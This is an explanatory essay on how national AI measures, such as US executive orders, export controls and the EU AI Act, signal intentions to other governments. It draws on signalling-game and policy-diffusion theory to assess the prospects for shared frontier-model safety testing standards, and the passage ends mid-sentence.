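# National AI policy as a signal to other governments, and the prospects for shared safety standards for frontier models

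## What a frontier AI safety standard is, and who can set one

A frontier AI safety standard is an agreed specification of how to test the most capable AI models for danger, or of how to respond to the results. No single standard covers all the countries where developers build and sell these models, so each government watches the others for clues to coming rules. For example, Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, in Europe and elsewhere, after an order from the US Department of Commerce. Two months later, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, cited the US export control as a reason for Korea to keep its own capacity to build frontier models. Ha told journalists at a press conference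 that such controls could return at any time, according to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

Ha inferred a future policy from a past act. An act that supports such an inference is a signal. A signal's value depends partly on the legal form of the measure, because some measures are far easier to reverse than others. Whether the signal brings countries closer to a shared standard depends on what they would share.

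### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears. Lawmakers need a fixed criterion, and many have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), while the US executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have met only the EU threshold.

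Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead defines a "covered frontier model" by its capability. A model is covered if its skill at cyber operations passes a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency sets. At the end of July, however, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the meaning of "frontier model" among the open questions. Governments also differ on vocabulary. Another US order, of 29 September, promotes the term "super intelligence" in place of AI, but Korea's science ministry has no plans to adopt it, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*.

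A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves dangerously. These don't always occur together. A model may be able to plan a break-in but never do so unasked, and a model with modest skills may still deceive its users. Evaluation before release is called pre-deployment testing.

A safety standard for frontier models may cover what to test, how to test it, or what to do about the result, and it may be voluntary or compulsory. Two governments can therefore each have a standard with no overlap between them.

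### Whom a rule binds, and who can undo it

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and repealing it takes another act of the legislature. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Stan (2026) reported in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* that the European Commission sent its first information requests under the Act to more than 30 AI providers on 1 September 2026. Statutes on other subjects can also cover AI companies. In October 2026 the British government tabled a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. According to Smith's (2026) reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

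An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law only where it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*), so it can bind a private company only if such a power exists. A later president can generally revoke it without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from labour policy. President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009.

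US policy on AI has reversed faster, and within one presidency. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and signed Executive Order 14409 seventeen months later. The 2026 order only loosely resembles the earlier one, because it creates a voluntary scheme, whereas the 2023 order required developers to report the results of safety tests. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* nevertheless treats it as a return to the earlier policy.

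Voluntary commitments are public pledges that companies have no legal obligation to keep. A company can drop one by announcing that it has done so. The Euronews headline *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the company pact of September 2026 with European law. In practice, companies can face considerable pressure to make voluntary commitments. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for government review after OpenAI, Google and others had done so. A government's power to restrict a company's exports presumably makes such requests harder to refuse.

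Expert bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issue technical standards. These standards have no legal force unless a statute, purchasing contract or treaty refers to them. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The issuing body can revise or withdraw a standard at any time, but a standard can still outlast the government that first wanted it, because companies may have built their procedures around it and several legislatures may have cited it.

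Some instruments combine voluntary and binding elements. Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers who follow it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties still apply to a developer that leaves the Code.

### One model, from hazard to decision

Suppose that a developer has finished training an imaginary model, M, and that a government institute has a month to test it before release.

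The evaluators first choose a hazard, in this case the danger that M could let an unskilled person break into a company's computer network. National institutes agree that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before building it, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the institutes' discussions from Britain's AI Security Institute. The choice also limits what anyone will learn, because a month spent testing for network intrusion yields nothing about biological weapons.

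Next they build a test of 50 simulated networks, each with a protected file that M must reach. Every design decision affects how well the score predicts what M can do in real life. If the evaluators borrow puzzles from public websites, M may have seen the answers in training. M will also look more dangerous than it is if the simulated networks have no human defenders. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites inflated scores and unrealistic test environments as reasons current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

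The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. With a plain instruction, M reaches the file in 18 of the 50 networks, or 36%. The evaluators then use a version of M without the training that makes it refuse, and give it hacking tools, better instructions and more time. It now succeeds in 29, or 58%. They read the transcripts to check that M did not exploit a flaw in the simulation. The higher figure estimates what a determined attacker could get out of M, and the lower one is closer to what an ordinary user would see. AISI's summary allows either approach, provided it suits the objective.

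The next step is to compare the score with a threshold, which ideally the evaluators fixed before they saw any scores. If the threshold is 50%, M's 58% exceeds it, but 50 tasks are a small sample. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 72% and includes the threshold. With 200 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be about 51% to 65%, entirely above the threshold. A usable standard has to specify in advance whether to compare the threshold with the best estimate, the top of the interval (the cautious rule) or the bottom (the permissive rule).

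It also needs a reason for choosing 50% rather than 30%. A risk model, which is a worked-out theory of how the capability would lead to real harm, could provide that reason. The institutes and companies in AISI's account had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models.

Somebody then has to decide what to do with M. The developer could release it as planned, add filters, restrict it to vetted customers or hold it back. The decision depends on the score, but also on how well companies defend their networks, how useful M is to the defenders, and whether a rival's model of equal skill is already on sale. The developer makes this decision under a voluntary commitment, but a statute may dictate it.

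### Five things that can converge separately

Convergence occurs when national rules or testing methods become more alike. Governments can converge in the risks they name, their testing methods, their thresholds, the legal duties that follow from a test result, and their willingness to accept one another's results. Progress in one of these areas does little to guarantee progress in the next.

Countries can agree on a risk more easily than on how to test for it. Two countries can both list AI-enabled cyberattack as a danger but test for it differently, using puzzles, simulated networks, or a trial that compares novices who have M's help with novices who do not. At present, agreement on method is mostly limited to principles. According to AISI, the institutes agree on clear objectives, quality checks and separate reports for each evaluation. They had not agreed on how flexible a report template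 should be, or on how to test a whole AI system (the model together with its tools and safeguards). Two institutes could therefore follow every shared principle and still report 36% and 58% for M.

If they did share a method, both would get 58%, but they would still have to decide what score is too high. A country whose hospitals run old software has reason to set a lower limit than a country with strong defences. Other governments also cannot copy the US threshold for cyber capability, because it rests on classified benchmarks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026.

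The same threshold can also carry different legal duties. Crossing it might require the developer to hold M back in one country, require a report in another, and have no legal effect in a third. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* presents this as tolerable, even useful, because standardised tests save money for companies working across borders whether or not a given country makes the tests compulsory. That seems right, but a government that wants no duties has less reason to pay for the tests.

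Stan reports in The Next Web that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a stronger claim at a G20 meeting in September 2026. She argued that the US arrives at protections similar to Europe's through court cases and state laws. Stan's American example is a settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. This is weak evidence about frontier models, which may cause harm so severe that a court case afterwards comes too late.

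Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results or approvals as its own. Even countries with identical laws may each insist on testing M, because accepting a foreign result means trusting the foreign institute's competence and its independence from the developer. The accepting country may also need to see the details of the test, and AISI's summary does not settle how much evaluators should disclose when a full description could help others reproduce a dangerous capability. But a small country with no AI law could decide next week to rely on British test results, so the five do not have to come in order.

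### The main actors

- The United States is home to most of the leading developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In September 2026 US officials urged G20 governments, in a text called the Carolina Principles, not to create new AI rules or regulators.
- The European Union has the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against developers of general-purpose models.
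- The United Kingdom relies on existing laws and regulators, though ministers have said that these may not always suffice, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). The government wants international agreement before a domestic AI law and plans to seek it through its G20 presidency in 2027, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. One motive is access: the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.
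- China has binding rules for public generative AI services and is not a member of the institutes' network. It did sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the US and the UK both declined to endorse, as the Law Gazette reported.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. Ten members form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: the US, Canada, the UK, France, the EU as a whole, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Britain coordinates it in 2026.
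- The developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in the US and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, build the models, run many of the tests themselves and control access before release.

### Dates, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US developers give the White House voluntary safety commitments |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI; the G7 issues a code of conduct for developers |
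| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; the UK and the US announce safety institutes |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| November 2024 | National institutes launch their international network |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
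| February 2025 | Paris AI summit; the UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute CAISI |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the EU Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
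| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic announces the suspension of access to two models after a US order |
| August 2026 | The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework |
| 1 September 2026 | The US launches the Carolina Principles; the Commission sends its first AI Act information requests |
| Late September 2026 | US developers and the Trump administration announce a voluntary pact; President Trump signs the "super intelligence" order |
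| October 2026 | The UK government tables a clause on powers over AI companies |
| December 2026 | The UK government puts international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law |

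## Theory: when a national measure tells other governments something

Ha Jung-woo's conclusion that American export controls could return at any time rested on a guess about intentions that nobody in Seoul could observe. Economists and political scientists analyse such guesses as signalling games. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the basic version, in which one player has private information, called its "type", and acts on it. A second player sees the action and chooses a response. In AI policy, the first player is a government that has just taken a measure on frontier models. Its type is either committed (it will follow with binding rules) or uncommitted (it won't). The second player is another government, which has to decide whether to draft its own rules, wait, or prepare its companies for foreign rules.

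The second government learns something only if one type was more likely than the other to take the measure.

### What an order does to an observer's belief

Suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 chance that a government is committed, and the government then issues an executive order on AI safety. The observer thinks that a committed government would issue such an order with probability 0.9. But orders are quick to write and may please worried voters, so an uncommitted government might well issue one too, with probability 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of commitment after the order is

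(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

So the order raises the observer's belief by only nine percentage points. If the order were so politically damaging or expensive that an uncommitted government would issue it with probability 0.1, the observer's belief would rise to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. The committed government is equally likely to issue the order in both cases, so the observer learns more in the second case only because an uncommitted government is less likely to issue it.

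An observer planning years ahead also needs to know whether the rules will last. If they have an even chance of being revoked later, the chance that they are introduced and last is 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.40. For the easily issued order, it is about 0.20. A foreign legislature considering copying the rules presumably cares more about the 0.40 chance that they last, while a company launching a product next spring cares about the 0.79 chance that they are introduced at all.

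Observers can also learn from the absence of an order. In the case where an order is easy to issue, a committed government fails to issue one one time in ten and an uncommitted government four times in ten. If no order comes, an observer's belief that the government is committed should therefore fall from 0.30 to about 0.10. The belief falls less when observers had little reason to expect an order. In a small country with no frontier developers, a committed government might issue one with probability 0.2 and an uncommitted government with probability 0.1, in which case the absence of an order lowers the belief only to about 0.28.

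### Why a high price is not enough

The idea of a costly signal comes from labour economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. In its numerical example, workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without studying. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's experience confirms the rule.

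Spence pointed out that if education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Suppose a government gains 10 from convincing others of its commitment, perhaps because allies will then align their rules with its own. The measure imposes a burden of 4 on a committed government and 12 on an uncommitted one. The committed government gains 6 overall by acting, while the uncommitted one would lose 2 and so doesn't act. Observers can therefore tell the two apart, as they can whenever the benefit lies between the two burdens. If the burden were 9 for both types, both would act, and the observer's belief would stay at 0.30. If the benefit rose to 15 with the original burdens, an uncommitted government would gain 3 by pretending, so a signal can stop working when being believed becomes more valuable.

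Spence's model fits governments imperfectly. His employer hires many people, sees how they perform and corrects the wage offer. Governments have watched only a handful of national measures on frontier AI play out, so a foreign ministry's estimate of 0.6 or 0.1 is little more than an educated guess. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate Spence's workers, so a more demanding signal isn't necessarily stronger evidence of sincerity. His applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but governments deal with one another for decades, so their reputations can provide some of the credibility that applicants get from the effort of education.

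### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that it can still be informative, within limits. In the paper's model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the true value.

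Suppose the strictness of a government's planned AI rules lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A second government wants to match the true value, but the first wants it to go 0.1 further, so that foreign companies face slightly tougher rules than its own. If the first government announced exact values, it would exaggerate, and the second would discount whatever it heard. At most two messages can be credible: "light" for values below 0.3 and "strict" for values above. The second government responds with the midpoint of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary of 0.3, the first government wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to send the wrong message. If it wanted the second government to go only 0.05 further, three messages could be credible. If it wanted 0.25 or more, no message would be informative.

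Crawford and Sobel found that signalling is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. The same sentence about AI safety should therefore be more informative between close allies than between rivals. Broad categories may be all that the parties can credibly communicate, so the vague language of summit declarations is not always evasive.

Governments can sometimes inform rivals through words as well. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) examines a case in which the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck correctly judged that a diplomatic message would convince Russia, which from then on expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. In Trager's model, a state with weak resolve may have good reason not to exaggerate it, because of how others would respond. A government might have a similar reason not to feign plans for strict AI rules, since developers could move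 their investment abroad before it had drafted anything.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments can also act to make their words more credible, and Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to do so. Leaders tie their hands when they create audience costs, meaning that they will suffer politically at home if they don't follow through. They sink costs when they spend resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

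The costs of 4 and 12 in the earlier example could arise as follows. Either type of government incurs a sunk cost of 3 from drafting the measure and arguing with industry. Dropping the measure later adds an audience cost of 9 in lost reputation. An uncommitted government is certain to drop it, so its total cost is 12. A committed government expects events to force a retreat one time in nine, so its expected cost is 3 + (1/9 × 9) = 4. Only the audience cost separates the types here, since both incur the same sunk cost. If the audience cost fell below 7, the uncommitted government would find it worthwhile to pretend to be committed.

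The figure might well fall below 7 in AI policy. Voters may hardly notice when a leader drops a promise about model testing, especially one made partly for foreign audiences. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries if breaking them appeared to benefit the United States.

Real measures usually mix the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilisation costs money but also improves the odds of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive later. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A public testing laboratory is a milder example, since the government cannot recover the money it spent, but the laboratory makes future rules cheaper to enforce.

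*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender's later conduct. This gives four mechanisms, the established sunk and tied-hands costs and the new instalment and reducible costs. Instalment costs are incurred in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs improved credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. If these results hold for governments, many low-cost gestures on AI safety are no more credible than a statement that costs nothing.

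Scholars disagree about how often governments tie their hands. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states mostly avoid it because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back out. Reiter holds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded flexibly enough that a member could stay out of a war without breaking it. The argument concerns commitments to fight, and Reiter expects more hand-tying where inflexibility is less dangerous. AI rules seem to fall between these cases. A mistaken testing rule won't start a war, but legislators who can't predict what models will do in two years have good reason to write escape clauses into a law. Observers therefore have reason to read those clauses as closely as the law's main duties.

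### Orders, pledges, statutes, budgets and bans

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements and public commitments to test models. It lists licensing requirements and investment in testing facilities as sunk costs. Sustained verification of AI systems is an instalment cost, as are tools that account for chip use in data centres. Investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost.

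The scheme is useful for sorting measures, but a label alone doesn't make a measure credible. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish it for backing down. Companies bear most of the cost of a licensing requirement, so other governments can learn about the sender from it only to the extent that the sender also suffers, through lobbying or lost investment. In each case, other governments still have to judge whether the measure would have been more burdensome for an uncommitted government.

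The table below applies these tests to five common measures. The entries are typical cases, and individual measures will differ.

| Measure | Cost to the government | How it can end | What others can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge collected by a government | Little; companies stake their own reputations | A company announces a change | Companies' present practice, and little about future law |
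| Executive order | Some political capital, plus audience costs if anyone is watching | A later president signs a revocation | The current president's priorities |
| Statute | Long bargaining and lost flexibility | The legislature passes another act | Duties that will probably outlast the government |
| Agency budget | Money now for equipment, salaries every year | The next budget cuts it | Capacity to test models, whatever the rules |
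| Ban on a model | Immediate lost sales and angry customers or allies | The government lifts it, possibly within days | Willingness to use its powers, with the motive often unclear |

Cost and permanence don't always go together. A ban can be very expensive and still be lifted within a month, so it is good evidence of what a government will do now but not of what it will require in five years. An agency budget attracts less attention than a ban or an order, but it may be the more useful clue to future testing, because trained evaluators are hard to assemble quickly and a government that isn't committed to testing has little use for them.

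Executive orders are a difficult case because a later president can revoke them. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) reported that Owen Daniels, who co-wrote the CSET study, discussed the Biden administration's new AI order in a December 2023 article that stressed the importance of clear signals. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Patell and Guest call this difficulty "type shift". In standard models a sender's type is fixed, but real governments change their staff and their views. Patell and Guest study a more extreme case than a testing rule, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival. Sunk and instalment costs fail in this case because an aggressive government would willingly accept them to avert an attack while it built up its advantage. This corresponds to a benefit far above 12 in the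 earlier example.

Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow that the United States would forfeit by breaking its word. They also consider measures that would make the feared action impossible, such as AI systems that reliably refuse to help with it, but nobody yet knows how to build or verify such systems. They are less pessimistic about realistic situations, in which rivals are unsure what American AI can do and partial reassurance may be enough. Most national safety measures have even lower stakes. But type shift is just as much of a problem for an executive order in a country that elects a president every four years.

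### Several audiences, several readings

A government that announces an AI measure addresses voters, companies, allies and rivals at once, which tends to weaken the signal abroad. If an order wins votes at home, even an uncommitted government has a reason to issue one, and foreign observers should raise the 0.6. A measure is more convincing when its sponsor loses votes or donations over it. Messages can also offend an audience the sender didn't have in mind. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cite American statements on "democratic AI", which may strain relations with partners who don't share the principles and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy.

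Companies also send signals, and foreign observers may not distinguish them from the state's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts, who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Such analysts would see a cautious order from Washington and an aggressive product launch in California as a single mixed signal.

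A safety measure can also look like industrial policy, so two observers can draw different conclusions from it without either making a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose both put the probability that a government is committed to safety at 0.30, then see it require expensive tests of all frontier models. One thinks an uncommitted government would hardly ever do this, and raises the estimate to 0.79. The other suspects the tests are meant to keep foreign competitors out, which an uncommitted government would like just as much, and raises it only to 0.39.

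Archival evidence suggests that officials do diverge in this way. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) examines more than 30,000 documents on British assessments of Nazi Germany and on American assessments of the Soviet Union under presidents Carter and Reagan. The records fitted best with what Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention. On this view, leaders interpret evidence through their own expectations and give great weight to vivid impressions such as personal meetings, sometimes neglecting costly signals. Those who already distrust an adversary tend to explain away its reassuring acts as products of economic or domestic interests. These cases concern military adversaries, and allies may judge one another's technology policy more accurately. However, allies may also have less intelligence to work with, since few governments assign analysts to a friend's regulatory plans.

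Governments often fail to notice that others have misread their signals. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that leaders generally think their intentions are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand, and so rarely check how others see them. In 1907–08 President Theodore Roosevelt played up the tension between the United States and Japan, expecting Britain to restrain Japan. British officials decided instead that Washington needed a warning, and became less willing to cooperate. In another of Jervis's examples, Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if fighting there damaged American property. Both Cuban factions hoped to gain from an intervention, so they began attacking that property. Restrictions on AI exports can misfire in a similar way. Ha saw Washington's June 2026 order, whatever its intent, as an argument for building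 Korean frontier models.

Observers also learn from a revocation, but what they learn depends on who revokes the order. In the earlier example, a costly order raised the observer's belief that the government was committed to 0.79. If a committed government would cancel its own order with probability 0.05 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.5, a cancellation lowers that belief to 0.28, slightly below its starting point. When a successor cancels the order, observers learn mostly about the successor, but they may also conclude that orders in that country don't last. If they now put the chance of revocation at 0.7, even an order that raises their belief in the government's commitment to 0.79 leaves only a 0.24 chance of lasting rules.

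It is uncertain whether observers reason this way. Jervis asked whether a reputation attaches to the leader, the regime or the country, and found neither good theory nor solid evidence. But he expected a poor reputation to be hard to repair, because people are slow to revise an image they have formed.

### The objection from interests and capabilities

A sceptic would say that governments don't need policy signals, because they can see which countries have the leading developers, the chips and the large markets, and can work out what those countries want. Such capabilities resemble what Jervis called indices, meaning evidence that is too hard to fake or too closely tied to a state's actual characteristics. A government can announce a policy much faster than it can build data centres. Yarhi-Milo's work gives this objection some support, because intelligence agencies did rely heavily on counts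 of an adversary's weapons. Ha's remarks are also compatible with it, since Korea may have wanted its own frontier models anyway and used the American order as a convenient reason.

Fearon argues in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) that rivals take visible interests and capabilities into account before a crisis begins, so a state's actions during the crisis matter for what they reveal beyond these. The same should apply to AI. Every government knew in 2023 that the United States led in frontier models, and had presumably planned for it. That lead persisted while American policy went from mandatory reporting to none, and then to voluntary reviews. An observer who followed only capabilities would have had no warning of either change.

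The reply shows only that governments would have reason to respond to signals, not that they do. Neither signals alone nor capabilities alone explain Yarhi-Milo's cases very well. For AI, the strongest evidence of a response would be a government changing its plans soon after a foreign measure, while its own interests and everyone's capabilities stayed much the same. An official's public explanation is weaker evidence, since officials can blame a foreign government whether or not it influenced their decision.

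## Theory: why governments adopt the same standard or keep their own

A government that has judged another's intentions correctly still has to decide whether to follow its example. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's decisions depend systematically on what others decided earlier. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and emulation (also called imitation). Governments may instead decide independently, even when their policies are similar. For example, two countries might pass similar AI laws in the same month because the same new model alarmed them both.

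### Four reasons to follow

Suppose one country starts testing every frontier model before release, and a neighbour is watching.

If the neighbour is learning, it waits for results, and becomes more likely to adopt the tests if they catch dangers that developers had missed and less likely if they only delay useful products. A government that learns this way can still reach the wrong conclusion. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Lee and Strang on rich countries that cut public employment. These governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

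When policy spreads through competition, a government watches the countries it competes with for investment and exports. It will avoid requiring tests if they drive data centres across the border, but will copy a rival's tests if customers start to prefer tested models. This mechanism assumes that governments can identify their rivals and see the economic effects fairly soon, which is doubtful for frontier AI.

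Coercion works when one country depends on another. A powerful country might require others to adopt its tests in return for access to its chips or markets, and a dependent country would then comply regardless of what the tests had found. Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer form, in which a powerful country's rule becomes the obvious one for everyone to settle on, as happened with the Basel Accord on bank capital.

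A government that imitates wants to resemble a country it admires, so it is likely to adopt that country's standard quickly, perhaps before it has anyone able to run the tests. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but that the treaties led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the four mechanisms statistically, using smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. When the share of a state's population living under a local restriction rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city in the state would adopt one rose by 49%. Having three equally sized neighbours without a restriction lowered a city's odds by 14%, presumably because it feared losing customers to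 them. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbour already had one. When they included all the mechanisms together, that last effect shrank to about 1.6 times the odds. Much of the apparent imitation was therefore probably learning. However, they had no direct measure of how well each city's law worked, and treated widespread adoption as an opportunity to learn.

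In their data, coercion mostly prevented adoption. State laws that barred cities from making their own rules cut the odds of a local restriction by 94%. Governments can also press each other not to adopt rules, and the US campaign at the G20 against new AI rules is a mild example.

### A game with two testing standards

Even governments that want a common standard may disagree about which one. For example, two hypothetical countries, Astria and Belmar, are choosing between testing standards A and B. Astria's developers already use A and Belmar's use B. The table gives Astria's payoff first.

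| Standards in use | Payoffs when differing is costly | Payoffs when each gains from keeping its own |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Both use B | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Astria uses A, Belmar uses B | 1, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Astria uses B, Belmar uses A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the middle column, either common standard is stable, because a country that left it would drop to 1. The country that commits first therefore picks the standard. If Astria writes A into law, Belmar can have 2 by following or 1 by refusing, so it follows. The commitment has to be believable, since Belmar might otherwise hold out for B.

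If neither government can commit first, both may choose at random. In that equilibrium, each picks its own favourite standard two-thirds of the time, so they end up with different standards in five cases out of nine. Each gets an average payoff of about 1.67, which is less than it would get if both adopted the other's favourite.

In the right-hand column, each country gets 2.5 when both keep their own standards. The gain might come from protecting local testing firms or keeping test details secret. Belmar would now leave a common standard A, because 2.5 is more than 2, and Astria would leave a common standard B for the same reason. Divergence, with Astria using A and Belmar using B, is the only stable outcome. Committing first no longer helps, because each country prefers its own standard whatever the other does.

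A country gets a payoff of 2 from adopting the other's standard, so it does better keeping its own if separate standards are worth more than that. If they were worth 2.2 to each country, Astria could still secure Belmar's agreement by giving it 0.3, perhaps as access to models or trained evaluators. Astria would then have 2.7 and Belmar 2.3, both more than 2.2. If separate standards were worth 2.5 to each country, no transfer could make both better off, because their combined payoff would be 5 either way.

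### Agreement among great powers

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that problems of this kind had shaped the rules for global communications, and that national power had decided the outcomes. No state could allocate the radio spectrum alone, so states agreed on shared rules, which changed as their relative power changed. They agreed on no rules for remote sensing by satellite, where power was lopsided and they disputed the basic principles. Frontier testing partly resembles both cases. A government with the leading developers on its own territory can test their models without foreign help, but it can do little about a dangerous model released abroad.

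Drezner (2005), in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition*, also argued that great powers play the main role in determining how far policies converge. A later essay for Cato Unbound (Drezner 2007) made the stronger claim that agreement among them is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Drezner used "great powers" to mean the governments of the largest markets, at that time the United States and the European Union. Each weighs the benefits of a common rule against the cost of changing its own.

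After the financial crises of the 1990s, both powers wanted stricter financial regulation. They set standards through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum, although developing countries faced high adjustment costs. On genetically modified crops, farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had too much at stake to compromise, so the two powers promoted rival standards and the rest of the world split between them. The finance case resembles the middle column of the table, and the crops case resembles the right-hand column.

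Adjustment costs should be low for now because AI testing is new, but they may rise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relays a warning that companies without clear guidance build a separate compliance system for each market, and that these systems are expensive to unify later. Governments that wait for the science to settle could therefore find it harder to agree.

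Drezner's claim that agreement among the great powers is sufficient looks weaker for AI than for finance. Even if the United States and the EU agreed on every detail of a test, developers in China could still release models that neither had examined. China's market is also now large enough to make it a great power in Drezner's sense, so an agreement would have to accommodate its existing rules too.

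### The Brussels effect

A single large market can sometimes spread its rules without any agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's influence on matters such as data protection. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere. In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, built on Bradford's work to ask whether the proposed AI Act would have either effect. They name five conditions that favour the de facto form:

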